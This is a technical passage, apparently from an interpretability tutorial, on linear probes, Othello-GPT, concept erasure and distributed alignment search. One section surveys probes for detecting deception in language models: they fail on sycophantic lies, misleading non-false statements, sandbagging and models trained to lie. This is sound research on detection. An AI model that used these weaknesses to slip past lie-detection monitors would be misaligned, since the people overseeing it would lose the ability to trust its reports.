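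Another of their measures is harder to interpret. It asks how much of the change in an activation, after an edit that should leave the concept alone, lies along the probe's direction:

R = 1 − average of |w · Δh| / ‖Δh‖

Here w has length one and Δh is the change in the activation. The ordinary probe scored 0.938 for replaced backgrounds. A random direction would score above 0.99 because the activations have tens of thousands of dimensions. Compared with that baseline, the probe is quite sensitive to the background despite its high score.

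If a text probe averages its scores over tokens, researchers can make a similar map from the score of each token. They can also read the examples that score highest and lowest along a direction, or have a language model describe how the two groups differ.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe for deception should also work on kinds of deception not in its training data. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Their logistic-regression probes scored above 0.95 AUROC within each kind and transferred well from one kind to another. The probes did not transfer to sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55 AUROC when the model changed its answer to match the user's.

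The probes also scored near 0.5 on a dataset that separates truth from what the user expects. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as the lie. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 on this dataset, and a probe for violated expectations close to 1. The results suggest that the probes followed neither consistently.

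A single probe that the team trained on all the datasets performed well on each one. They concluded that the model has general truth directions which the separate probes had missed. Probes had also transferred better in Llama models before chat training than after. For the 70B model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after, so the same probe design may need new tests after a model is retrained.

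The UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar limit for models with up to a trillion parameters. Across 31 open models, four kinds of lie detector worked better on prompted lies in more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to lie. The models' written reasoning confirmed their hidden beliefs, so the detectors are less likely to have failed because the models believed their own false answers.

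Even perfect transfer can mislead if the datasets share a format. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe for a small Qwen model scored 1.000 in all six transfers between three subjects, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template that all the deceptive examples shared. The label can also be narrower than the concept. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, so a probe for falsehood may miss this kind of deception.

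Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated whether probes transfer poorly because the training data lack the right information. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios with an incentive to lie, then tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

The team restricted the probe to a few of the first 100 principal components of the training activations. A greedy search added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain, refitting the probe's weights on the role-playing data each time. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and they scored the resulting probe on test-domain examples that the search had not used.

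| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-playing data was therefore enough to learn nearly the right weights once the components had been chosen. But they were chosen using labels from the test domain, so the third row is an upper limit, not a way to detect an unknown kind of deception. Using the same number of highest-variance components did far worse on both datasets. Using the components that the original probe relied on most did no better than using the full activations.

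For the second row, a language model that had not seen the test data read the examples at both ends of each component and rated how well the contrast between them would generalise. The 19 components with its top rating closed 78 percent of the gap to the greedy search on the insider trading report but only 25 percent on sandbagging. On a third dataset, also about insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

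Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the components from separate data. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest characters (such as a whistleblower), and its default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. They did the same for sycophancy, using five sycophantic characters, five non-sycophantic ones, and the assistant.

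Then they trained probes on just three numbers per example, its coordinates along the first three components. On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of datasets. Some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as expected if the restriction had removed cues specific to that dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups, but the grouping suggests that "sycophancy" may cover two behaviours that the model represents differently.

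### What a failed transfer leaves open

Low accuracy in a new domain can mean that the probe learned the wrong feature, that the model represents the concept differently there, or only that the probe's scores have shifted relative to its threshold. Suppose true statements scored around +2 and false ones around −2 in training, but around +5 and +1 in the new domain. A probe with its threshold at zero would classify every statement as true and get 50 percent accuracy on a balanced test set, but its AUROC would stay high because it still ranks true statements above false ones. A few labelled examples are enough to move the threshold to 3.

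A low AUROC requires further tests. The table shows the results one would expect in the clearest cases.

| Explanation | AUROC in the new domain | Original probe on conflict cases in the old domain | Probe retrained in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | High | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Wrong feature | Low | Fails | Succeeds if the concept is readable |
| Concept represented differently | Low | Succeeds | Succeeds |

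The conflict cases are those where the concept and the suspected feature disagree, such as cells B and C in Lu's design. Testing them in the old domain keeps the subject and format the same, so a failure there suggests that the probe follows the feature. Retraining the probe in the new domain shows whether the activations there contain a usable signal. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on a dataset of common misconceptions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a dataset of hallucinated answers, while a retrained probe scored 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. The paper describes this as a failure "of orientation, not of absence". It is right that a signal separating the labels is present, but that signal could be a new correlated feature, so the retrained probe needs its own floor and conflict cases.

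The angle between two probes can mislead as well. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found low cosine similarities between truth probes for most pairs of tasks and took this as evidence against a universal truth direction. Ying and colleagues point out that activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, while the ordinary cosine counts all of them equally. They weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

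cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine between their directions. Two probes can therefore be nearly at right angles and still rank the examples in much the same way.

Training one probe on both domains shows whether a single direction can work in both. The probe can succeed even if the model has no shared representation, because it may have added together two directions that each work in only one domain. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility for their own general direction. Adding that direction to a model's computation slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while most of the domain-specific directions increased it. A third domain, left out of training,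 gives a better test, because there is no particular reason to expect a sum of two domain-specific directions to work there.

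## Recognising a probe that misses a concept the network has

A low score shows only that this kind of probe, with these labels and this much data, could not read the concept from this activation, so the network may still have the concept. The best-known example of such a miss comes from a small network trained on the board game Othello.

### A board that the first probe could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Since the position of the discs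 determines which moves are legal, the network seemed likely to keep track of the board.

The team trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate, in percent, across all layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe's accuracy alone would suggest that the network had learned little about the board. Empty squares made up 53 percent of the total, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed at random between black and white on the rest would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent. The best linear probe scored 79.6 percent.

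The probe with a hidden layer showed that the network's activations contained the board state. The probe could have learned the rules for flipping discs itself, but then it should also have done much better than the linear probe on the untrained network, and it did not. Li and colleagues also adjusted activations until this probe's output showed a changed disc, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the changed board. They concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

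Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy, which shows that the first linear probe had failed because of its labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy, 99.5 percent.

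For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activation stores m and t along two directions, reading the colour is the same problem as telling whether exactly one of two bits is 1. A linear probe can't solve that problem, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

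Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which needed several steps of gradient descent through the non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

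In 2026, Garg calculated a floor for these probes from a record of who placed a disc on each square and when, ignoring all flips. For black, white and empty, a linear probe scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 from a non-linear classifier. A linear classifier gave a slightly fairer floor of 0.76, and adding the activations to the record of placements did not improve its score. For mine, theirs and empty, the linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81.

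So the first linear probe gave no evidence that the network tracks flips, even though the network does. Comparing a probe with a floor guards against crediting the network with too much, but it can't show that the probe was trained on the wrong labels.

### Concepts that are linearly encoded but not linearly readable

Changing the labels made the Othello board readable with a linear probe because the network had a separate direction for each square's state. Even with the right labels, a linear probe can fail if the network stores many concepts in few dimensions.

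Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. (This is Nikhil Garg, not the Pranjal Garg who calculated the floors.) Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per concept:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the strength of concept i in the input and a_i is its vector. Linear accessibility means that for each concept there is a probe vector b_i such that b_i · h is within a small error ε of z_i. Substituting the sum for h gives

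b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i · a_j)

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference from other concepts. Each probe vector must be nearly at right angles to the vectors of all the other concepts, but the concept vectors a_i don't have to be at right angles to each other. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and it adds up when several concepts are present at once.

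The smallest example squeezes two concepts, each absent (0) or present (1), into a single number, h = z₁ + 2z₂. The four combinations give four different values, so the activation determines both concepts:

| First concept | Second concept | h |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 1 |
| Absent | Present | 2 |
| Present | Present | 3 |

The first concept is present when h is 1 or 3, and no single threshold separates those values from 0 and 2. But if the second concept never occurs in the training data, a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training example correctly. The same probe wrongly detects the first concept when h is 2, so a perfect score on combinations seen in training does not guarantee success on new ones.

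Suppose at most k of the m concepts are present in any input. By a known result, a non-linear method can recover all of them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a million concepts with 100 present at once, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Many language models fall between the two, with about 4,000. The calculation sets unknown constants to one, so the figures are only illustrative. The linear bound is for reading every concept accurately in every combination, and a network could still give a few important concepts directions with little interference.

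Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the effect on simulated activations, for which they knew the true concepts and vectors. The task was to tell whether the first concept had a strength above 0.5. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data and tested on those combinations. They compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which searches separately for each activation for a short list of concepts whose vectors add up to it. For a matrix W whose columns are the concept vectors, it finds the strengths z that minimise

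½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the second term penalises the sum of the absolute strengths and so favours short lists. A simple classifier then predicts the label from z.

| Method | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, vectors learned from the data | 0.92 |
| Sparse coding, true vectors | about 0.97 |

The last row shows that the activations held enough information for almost perfect answers, so the linear probe's errors did not mean the concept was absent. Some of those errors may have come from the probe using a different concept as a shortcut, which can happen when the two always appear together in training.

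The advantage of learned vectors held for up to about 500 concepts. With many more, sparse coding learned poor vectors and performed worse than the linear probe, although sparse coding with the true vectors still worked. Sparse autoencoders, which must also learn the vectors, had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

On real activations the difference is much smaller. Across eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent on Gemma-2-2B and a linear probe averaged 95.6 percent. This was an ordinary held-out test, because no public dataset of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts for testing. It is therefore still unknown how often linear probes miss concepts in real language models for this reason.

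### Signs that a probe is underfitting

Several patterns suggest that a low score comes from the probe or its training, although each has other possible explanations.

| Sign | What it suggests | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out errors are both high | The probe can't express the concept, or the labels don't match what the network stores | The concept is absent |
| The held-out score still rises with more data | The probe has too few examples | The score may level off at the floor |
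| A stronger probe does much better | The concept is non-linear, or simple under other labels | The stronger probe has learned the task itself |
| Weaker regularisation raises the held-out score | The penalty was suppressing a useful direction | The gain is luck from trying many settings |
| Steering works where reading fails | The network can use something that the probe missed | Later layers compute the answer after the steering |

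High training error is informative only when there are clearly more examples than dimensions. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's 512-number activations could fit 300 colour labels perfectly. It would then do badly on new positions, which would look like memorising even though the real problem was the choice of labels.

Too little data can also make a suitable probe look weak. Garg's non-linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.89 after training on about 4,700 positions per square. The original probe, trained on more data, scored about 0.98. Garg describes the new scores as lower bounds. The probes also differed in other ways, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

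For a stronger probe, the comparison with an untrained network matters most. If the probe's hidden layer had helped equally on the trained and untrained Othello networks, the gain would more likely have come from the probe itself.

A ridge penalty favours high-variance directions, so the probe can miss a concept that lies along a direction with little variance. If a smaller penalty raises the score on validation data, the original penalty was too strong.

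Steering results need more careful interpretation. Nadaf tested two methods, steering with function vectors and reading through the model's own output layer, on 72 model-task combinations. Each method counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10 percent. Steering worked without reading in 10 combinations, and reading worked without steering in 3. On the capitals task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88 percent accuracy and reading at most 5.6 percent.

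Nadaf then tried the probes with one hidden layer on the ten cases, with shuffled labels as a control. The probes could read the answer in five of them, so the first method of reading had missed information that the activations held. The clearest case was naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, where the score rose from 8 to 91 percent, while the control scored 35 percent.

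The other five cases are weaker evidence of hidden information than they seem. Three involve the typical colours of objects. There are so few common colours that a probe can put the right one in its top ten without using the activation, and the control scored at least as high as the real probe. A fourth involves synonyms, and the right answers for held-out words may never occur as training labels.

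A function vector may also work by causing later layers to compute an answer that the activation didn't yet contain. Steering was most effective in early layers, while the output layer could usually decode answers only from late ones. The Othello interventions are easier to interpret because Nanda and colleagues used the same direction for decoding and steering.

### When erasure leaves the concept behind

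Missing a concept also causes problems in erasure experiments, where researchers delete what a probe finds and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If the probe finds only part of the concept, the network can still use the rest.

A common way to erase a concept is iterative nullspace projection, introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

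1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, and scale its weight vector w to length one.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation: h′ = h − (w · h) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always naming the most common class.

The repetition is necessary because activations often hold the same information along several directions. But the stopping rule guarantees only that linear classifiers fail. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier could at first distinguish male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy had fallen to 49.3 percent, but a network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0 percent.

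If a researcher ran the procedure on occupied squares in the Othello network with the labels "black" and "white", the first linear classifier would perform close to chance. The procedure would soon stop, leaving the "mine" and "yours" directions almost untouched. The network would keep predicting legal moves, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the colours of the discs.

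Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the procedure into a test of whether a network uses a concept. They applied it to BERT's prediction of words in five steps:

1. Record BERT's final activations for 100,000 words labelled with a grammatical or semantic property.
2. Run nullspace projection until a linear classifier is within one percentage point of always naming the most common class.
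3. Feed the changed activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.
5. Return the property to the activations as an added label vector, retrain the prediction layer, and check whether accuracy recovers.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, in percent.

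| Property | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

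Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions, so the procedure clearly removed something that BERT used. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing them took 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

Removing phrase boundaries had no harmful effect, although linear probes had predicted them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't use the boundaries at this stage. But the procedure removed only what linear classifiers could find, so BERT may still have had the boundaries in another form. The result also changed when the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase ends then lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered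 it only to 57.3 percent.

Another of their experiments shows that erased information can reappear in later layers. They removed part-of-speech information at one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers must have recovered most of the information from what the linear procedure had left.

### When erasure removes too much

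Erasure can also fail in the opposite direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely on a correlated feature even when the concept alone separates the classes perfectly. This happens because probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example, use the correlated feature if doing so increases that distance.

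Their illustration has two numbers per activation, one for profession (m) and one for gender (p). The network's task is to predict the profession, and it uses only the sign of m. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of activation:

| Original (m, p) | After one projection | After two projections |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
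| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

The sign of p gives the gender in every case. A probe that uses only p has a margin of 1, but one that uses m + p also classifies every case correctly and has a margin of √2, so training favours m + p. Removing that direction turns the first two kinds of activation into zeros, so the network has to guess the profession for them and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. A new probe can still read gender from the other two kinds, so the procedure runs again and deletes everything that was left, after which the network has to guess in every case.

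An erasure experiment would show a large drop in accuracy and wrongly suggest that the network had relied on gender. On four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that nullspace projection removed more of the features needed for the main task as those features became more correlated with the concept, until the classifier was guessing at random.

Restoring the property to the representation, as in the last step of amnesic probing, doesn't fully solve this. If gender and profession agree in 95 percent of cases, a retrained prediction layer can infer the profession from the restored gender label. Accuracy then recovers to about 95 percent even if the procedure deleted both properties.

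Fewer projections do less damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes removing the difference between the class averages in a single step. On gender in word vectors, this hid the concept from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the relations between other words less. In the example with four kinds of activation, the average is (0, 2) for one gender and (0, −2) for the other, so this method would remove p without changing m. But if the first two kinds were three times as common as the others, the averages would be (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), and the method would again remove some of the information about profession.

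*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applies both mean projection and LEACE to amnesic probing. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a concept, but not necessarily non-linear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of non-linear probes to remove some non-linear information too, though a stronger probe might still find more.

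### Checking an erasure

The most important check after erasing a concept is to train a new probe on the changed activations, one stronger than the probe that guided the erasure. Ideally it should be as powerful as the layers that follow, because those layers may recover what a linear probe can't. It also needs its own held-out data, since a strong probe can memorise its training data and then fail whether or not the erasure worked.

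The second check is to remove the same number of random directions, several times, and compare the damage with that from the original erasure. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a random direction usually contains little of that variation, so removing it may do little damage. Removing directions with about as much variance as the erased ones makes the comparison fairer.

The two checks together determine how to interpret the result:

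| Fresh, stronger probe | Network's accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still reads the concept | No worse than after random removal | Inconclusive, because the network may use what remains |
| Still reads the concept | Clearly worse than after random removal | The network used something that the erasure removed, perhaps part of the concept or a correlated feature |
| Fails | No worse than after random removal | Evidence that the network doesn't need the concept at this layer, as far as this probe can tell |
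| Fails | Clearly worse than after random removal | The network used the concept or a correlated feature |

Neither check distinguishes the concept from a correlated feature. To separate them, researchers can train probes for the suspected features before and after the erasure. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a probe for profession would have lost accuracy after the first projection, showing that the procedure was removing more than gender.

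## Training a subspace search and judging its fit

An erasure experiment can only remove what a probe has found. Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs no probe, but the directions it learns can also overfit or underfit.

### The procedure

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and otherwise no. The search goes as follows:

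1. Write down the hypothesised algorithm. Here it computes two true-or-false variables, whether the amount is above the lower price and whether it is below the upper price, and answers "Yes" if both are true.
2. Draw pairs of a base and a source input, and choose which variable to exchange. Run the algorithm on the base with that variable's value from the source. Its output, the counterfactual answer, is the label for the pair.
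3. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of directions k.
4. Run the network on both inputs, patch the base activation along the k directions, and compare the network's answer with the label.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent, keeping the network frozen, and repeat.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

Suppose the base input has an amount of $9.50 and limits of $1.30 and $8.55. The amount is above the lower limit but not below the upper one, so the answer is "No". The source input has an amount of $1.00 and limits of $2.00 and $6.00. Its answer is also "No", but because the amount is not above the lower limit. If we copy the second variable, whether the amount is below the upper limit, from the source, both variables are true and the algorithm predicts "Yes". Such pairs are especially informative because neither input's answer is "Yes", so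 an intervention that just copies the source's answer will fail.

With directions a₁, …, a_k, the patched activation is

h′ = h_base + Σ (a_i · h_source − a_i · h_base) a_i

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k. The directions have length one and lie at right angles to each other, which prevents the search from stretching the activation as well as rotating it. Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −Σ log p(y* | base input, with h′ in place of h_base)

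where the sum runs over the training pairs and y* is the counterfactual answer. For an algorithm with two variables, the search learns two sets of directions at right angles to each other, and a training pair can exchange either variable or both.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate search at each of seven layers and at every token position from the first digit of the amount onwards. They also searched at the position just before that digit, where the model had not yet received any of the amount, so a high score there would have been a warning. As with probes, researchers should use validation pairs to choose the layer and position.

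The same applies to choosing between training runs. Geiger et al. and Wu et al. each reported the best of three runs from different random starting points. Wu et al. justify this by noting that gradient descent can get stuck, so a low score from one run may mean only that it missed the best directions.

### How many numbers the search fits

Alpaca's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so one direction consists of 4,096 trained numbers, and 256 directions consist of about 1.05 million. The intervention depends only on the subspace that the directions span, so k directions have k(4,096 − k) free parameters. That is 4,095 for one direction and 983,040 for 256.

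With 400 training pairs, as in CausalGym, a single direction has ten trained numbers per pair, and 256 directions would have about 2,600 per pair. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, studied networks with 16 units per layer, where a full rotation has 256 entries. They trained it on 640,000 pairs, or 2,500 pairs per entry. They report training scores, but with so much data, memorising is unlikely to explain them.

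A large number of pairs can also make memorising seem less likely than it is. For example, 110 prompts give 11,990 ordered pairs of a base and a source, but all of these pairs reuse the same 110 activations. The number of different prompts, words and templates is a better guide to the risk of memorising.

### Learning the dimension

In ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses k. Finding the best k for an activation with 1,024 dimensions could take 1,024 separate searches, so in practice researchers try a few values and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS, the version that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the dimension along with the directions. It rotates the whole activation with a matrix R and gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

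m_i = σ((i − u)/β) × σ((v − i)/β)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and u and v are learned boundaries. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. The patched activation mixes base and source in these proportions:

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

where ∘ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. If u is 0, v is 200 and β is 10, coordinate 190 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 210 has a weight of 0.27. A small shift of the boundary then changes the output slightly, and gradient descent can use that change to adjust the boundary. If β falls to 1, the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training lowers β gradually, and the final test uses only weights of 0 or 1.

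In the successful searches on Alpaca, each variable ended up with 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions, and IIA stayed stable while the subspace shrank. In the unsuccessful searches, the subspace shrank until it had no dimensions left. Even the successful searches kept about 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions for each variable, and the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, so Boundless DAS spares the researcher from choosing the subspace's width but doesn't reduce the risk of overfitting. The learned width may also be larger than necessary.

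### Testing for overfitting

New pairs are a weak test if they contain old words. Arora and colleagues generated the sentences in CausalGym by filling templates with interchangeable phrases, so a test sentence that never appeared in training can still consist entirely of phrases that did. A stronger test changes the words, the template or the form of the answer. Wu and colleagues made several such changes without retraining the directions:

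| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Limits used in training, $5.49 and $8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New limits, $2.51 and $5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The first two rows are for an algorithm with only the lower-price variable, and the last two are for the algorithm with both. IIA barely fell in any of the tests. Each score is the highest over all sites, so luck could have raised it a little, but the pattern of scores across sites also stayed much the same. With the new answer words, the pattern changed mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the model was probably already preparing to output a specific word.

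Failure on a new format is harder to interpret. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) used a multiple-choice task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it, with four labelled options. They ran DAS on the language model Gemma-2-2B to find directions for the position of the right option, using capital letters as labels. The directions worked on every pair of base and source questions when both had lowercase labels, and usually worked when only the source had digits. But when the base had digits, DAS and two related searches succeeded on only 45 to 49 percent of pairs, compared with about 32 percent for a random subspace.

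Memorising the capital letters would not explain why sources with digits worked so well. The directions apparently hold the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the model relies partly on something else when it answers questions with digits.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a version of Gemma 4 that reads both text and images. They searched for subspaces that encode the result of an addition or subtraction, and scored them on a scale where a random subspace gets 0 percent and one trained on the test format gets 100 percent. Subspaces trained on text and tested on images, or the reverse, averaged 45.5 percent. When the arithmetic operation was the same in both formats, the average was 53.2 percent, and a fitted rotation and rescaling raised it to 91.4 percent on new expressions. The original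 subspaces were therefore not just a result of overfitting. The model seems to arrange numbers in a similar way for text and images, but along different directions.

### Arbitrary labels

Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks to DAS by replacing the answer words with unrelated ones. In a task where the model should continue with "he" or "she", the search had to make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". These words have no connection to gender, so success on the control task measures what the search can produce by itself.

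They scored interventions by the log odds ratio instead of IIA. For a base that should be followed by "is" and a source that should be followed by "are", this is

log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

where p is the model's probability before patching and p′ its probability afterwards. Suppose patching changes the probabilities from 0.8 for "is" and 0.1 for "are" to 0.2 and 0.6. The score is then log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. A score of zero means that patching had no effect on the odds. As with probes, selectivity subtracts the control score.

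The table gives averages over the 29 tasks in CausalGym for two Pythia models. Each method supplied a single direction.

| Method | 410M, real task | 410M, selectivity | 6.9B, real task | 6.9B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

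DAS had by far the largest effect on the real tasks, but most of its lead disappeared once the control was subtracted, and the probe was clearly more selective than DAS on the larger model. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. The probe's selectivity is higher than its score on the real task, so some control scores must be negative, and subtracting them inflates the probe's selectivity.

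A high control score doesn't mean the concept is absent. This control keeps the real classes and changes only the answer words, whereas the original control tasks for probes gave each word a random label, so the search still has to find a difference between the two classes in the activation. A high score shows that DAS can connect this difference to words for which the model never uses it. A large effect on the real task is therefore weak evidence that the model itself connects the difference to that task's answer words.

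### Untrained networks

Running DAS on an untrained network gives another reference point. In Geiger and colleagues' random networks, DAS rose above chance only when the layers were very wide. Language models are wide enough for this to be a concern, and Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect even in a newly initialised Pythia-1B.

Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which got almost none of the price questions right. IIA ranged from 0 to 69 percent across token positions. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 percent. At the positions near 66 percent, the search had found directions that pushed the model towards "Yes" or "No" without distinguishing the two cases. The search could also make the model say "dog" or "give".

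In the robustness tests, the trained network's IIA hardly changed with new prices, added text or different answer words. The random network's IIA fell to 0 percent in every test, and also when the team moved the directions to a second random network. The 69 percent on the first random network therefore shows how high an IIA the search can reach by exploiting accidental features of one network and one set of prompts. It doesn't mean that 69 points of a trained network's IIA are spurious.

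A baseline that takes less compute keeps the trained network and replaces the learned rotation with a random one. At one site in Alpaca, this lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53, which shows that the learned directions mattered. But the random rotation isn't trained, so measuring how much a search gains by fitting chance patterns requires running the search on the untrained network or with the arbitrary labels.

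### Testing for underfitting

A search can fail because it replaces too little of the activation. To check for this, researchers usually repeat the search with several subspace dimensions k, using the same pairs and number of training steps, and plot interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs. If held-out IIA is still rising at the largest k, even that subspace was probably too small. If training IIA keeps rising with k while held-out IIA falls, the extra directions are overfitting the training pairs.

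Juan and colleagues had 3,840 dimensions available. In their preliminary sweep, k = 32 gave the highest IIA, but they chose k = 22, the smallest size tested that kept at least 90 percent of that IIA in all four conditions (addition and subtraction, in text and in images). At this size, the model produced the complete predicted number in 69 to 86 percent of interventions. They accepted a slight underfit in return for a smaller subspace, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the remaining failures as evidence against the hypothesis.

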